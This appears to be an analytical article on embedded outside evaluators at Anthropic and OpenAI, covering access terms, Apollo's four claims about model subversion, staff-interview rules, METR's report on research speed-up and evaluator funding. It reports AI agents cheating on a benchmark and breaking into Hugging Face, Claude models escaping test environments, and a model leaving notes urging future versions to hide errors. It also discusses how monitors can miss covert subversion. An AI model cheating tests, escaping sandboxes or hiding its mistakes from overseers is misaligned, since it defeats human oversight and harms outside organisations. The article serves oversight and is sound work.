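Outside evaluators usually receive a model shortly before its release, which is too late to prevent some of the worst incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Claude models also escaped test environments Anthropic had meant to seal and got into outside organisations' systems. In both cases the harm happened during testing, so an evaluator who waited for the final checkpoint could not have prevented it.

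Bad behaviour can also develop during training and be invisible by the end. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 0.1% of tasks early in training, 4% halfway through and 0.1% at the end. A test of the final checkpoint can give the same 0.1% whether the company removed whatever encouraged the hiding or only penalised the cases its monitors noticed, which could have taught the model to hide better.

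Apollo Research argues that such tests will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. It wants outsiders to do "training-run assessments", or at least to verify what developers claim about their training. An assessor would study the intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, the model's recorded attempts at those tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument doesn't depend on who the assessor is.

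### The September promises

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to bring independent evaluators into the companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would also bring in independent evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories. The Accord is voluntary, unlike the Illinois audit law. It also commits companies to less than Altman had promised, because a company can commission an independent assessment without giving anyone employee-level access.

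Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating terms, had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A follow-up Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, adds that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

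### Two programmes

Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is wary of sharing architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

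METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

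OpenAI followed on 16 November with first-phase agreements with four organisations. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

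| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checkpoints | METR works in the internal systems much as Anthropic's risk teams do; no public list of the checkpoints it may use | OpenAI and Apollo agree on specific models and periods; METR samples checkpoints from one selected training run |
| Who runs the tests | METR makes its own assessments; SecureBio reviews part of a report | The assessors, with tools and computing power from OpenAI in Apollo's case |
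| Who pays | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment; OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors payment or subsidised use of its models |
| What the company may redact | For METR, information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
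| Who publishes | METR, without Anthropic's approval; SecureBio, with it | The assessors, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

METR may say publicly whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

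### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Their assessment starts from four claims about subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims and much of the agreement. The table lists the kind of evidence relevant to each claim and how a reassuring result could still be wrong.

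| Claim | Relevant evidence | How a reassuring result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training tasks, rewards, recorded reasoning and intermediate checkpoints | The reward looks sensible on paper, but the model also earned it by concealing failures |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Earlier test results and new tests by Apollo | The model recognises the test, or the test is too weak |
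| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | The monitors missed the attempts |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model's written reasoning, and tests of the monitors | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

The claims support one another, and the fourth matters most. Suppose OpenAI's models attempt subversion ten times during internal use. If the monitors catch 90% of attempts, they will almost certainly flag at least one. If they catch only 5%, there is a 60% chance that they flag none and the logs look clean. A clean log is therefore good evidence for the third claim only if Apollo can also support the fourth. There is reason to check the fourth claim, because in October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's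 internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

Stating the claims in advance has some of the benefits of preregistration. Apollo has said it will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims, and that each will list the questions it couldn't assess. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, it could not quietly write a report about red teaming instead, because readers already know what it set out to test.

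The design's weakness is that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. An embedded employee who notices something odd in another project can follow it up, while an assessor with this contract may have to ask first. OpenAI may also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check the reason for a refusal without seeing the material.

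### Information from employees

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team ran a deception test four times and kept only the last result. Apollo could search the evaluation records for the other three runs and publish the finding if they are there. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

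The rule has a sensible basis, since an engineer can misremember or repeat a rumour about another team. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to attest to true claims. But the rule is most restrictive where selective disclosure is hardest to detect. If someone deleted the three runs, the engineer's memory may be the only evidence of them, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

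Employees may also hesitate to talk because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, shortly before the programme began. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied leaking intellectual property.

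OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. It said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns and remained committed to embedded assessors.

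OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The two are partly compatible. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which could describe the same conversations that the researchers regarded as their job. Even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who doesn't know what they may share has good reason to say less to an assessor. Clear written rules would help, and Anthropic's comparison with an alignment colleague is at least easy to understand.

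### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz thinks it does not. He welcomes the choice of assessors, sees value in their investigations, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he points out that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He sees this as an apparent retreat and hopes the first phase will lead to more.

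Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scope is very narrow. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots," she says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly.

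OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which are chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. The company also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Ahmad's reply reasonably defends the programme's value, but not the claim that it provides employee-like access. An employee at OpenAI does not need permission to talk to a colleague about work. The restriction matters more for finding out which tests the company has left out of its reports than for rerunning a test.

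### What METR can find in a training run

METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closer to solving that problem. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, read records of the model's attempts during training and evaluation, and see what the company's misalignment monitors recorded. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more.

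With this access, METR could compare a published score with the others in the evaluation records. If OpenAI had tested the same checkpoint ten times and published only the best result, METR could find the other nine, provided the records were complete. It could also notice a test that the model kept failing until someone changed the scoring rule. Because METR can query the checkpoints, it can rerun a doubtful test instead of relying on old files.

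Rare misbehaviour will still be hard to find. If a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 training attempts, METR would need to sample about 30,000 attempts at random for a 95% chance of seeing an example. METR can use the monitoring records to narrow the search, but they contain only what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Its assignment includes failures the monitors may have missed, so it also needs to search the raw records with its own tools.

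The assessment covers one run. If OpenAI trained several models, tested them all and released the safest, METR would see only that model's history and could not tell how much of its good score was luck. METR would also rely on OpenAI for the list of tests. It could check the list against independent traces, such as logs of the computing power used for evaluations, if OpenAI gave it those logs.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

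By early December 2026, neither programme appeared to have produced a published assessment under its new terms. The closest example is METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, which came from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff.

Anthropic claimed in its August risk report that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The evidence comes from capability benchmarks, but this is a safety claim because Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time its research reaches that speed. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere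 from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. METR explained that it had included newer models Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, the last of which finished training in September or October. The difference is small next to METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't show that the system card was wrong. But an outsider with only the public models could not have calculated METR's figure.

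The public cannot check much of the rest either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the redactions include most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, slightly below Anthropic's threshold. If AI accounts for all of it, Anthropic has reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but readers who disagree have little evidence with which to challenge her.

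METR's estimate describes the situation two months after Anthropic made its claim, so the claim could still have been true when Anthropic made it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

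That is a serious argument against publishing a recipe for faster research, but a weaker one against letting a second evaluator read the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement. It is also unclear whether METR's embedded team will be able to publish more. Its agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, but Anthropic considers information about computing power and training sensitive, and much of the evidence on the speed of AI research concerns those subjects.

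Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. METR's report illustrates the difference between access and evidence. METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data, but readers got only part of the evidence for its conclusions. The conclusions are still useful, because METR's expertise and its freedom to disagree with Anthropic make them more credible than the company's own statement would be.

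### Who pays the evaluators

METR has already shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low.

METR is funded by donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no compensation for its work but accepts access and tokens from AI companies. A company therefore can't punish METR by cutting a fee, but it could end the access METR's work depends on.

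Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly for evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also lists financial and operational independence among its conditions for evaluators. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could damage their joint business. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding are unsettled and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

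Goodfire may also be more of a contractor than an evaluator. Its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. Its work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't count as an outside check until Goodfire publishes findings that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private.

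Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with some of this. Apollo Research, for example, excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, who may want to be invited back.

### Repeating an embedded evaluation

An embedded team can replicate a company's test far more faithfully than an outsider can. It can load the checkpoint named in the system card, use the original harness and settings, and compare its result with every recorded run. If METR did this and got the published figure, a reader would have good reason to believe it. But she would then be relying on METR instead of the company, and METR can make mistakes too.

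A second team with the same access could test METR's result as METR tested the company's. OpenAI's four assessors do not provide this check, because each has a different task. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a problem, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if OpenAI withheld the same records from both, the second team might add almost nothing. The teams should therefore choose their own methods, and at least one should be able to ask for material that the other did not receive.

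Having more teams inside a company also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company could reduce the risk by having the second team work on its premises and repeat only the few tests that the main conclusion depends on. Repeating those tests would take much less time than another four-month assessment.

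The second team would also need the same models. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights may not cover every intermediate checkpoint that an embedded evaluator has tested. The contract could require the company to keep those checkpoints, along with the prompts, transcripts and scores behind each published conclusion, long enough for another team to repeat the work.
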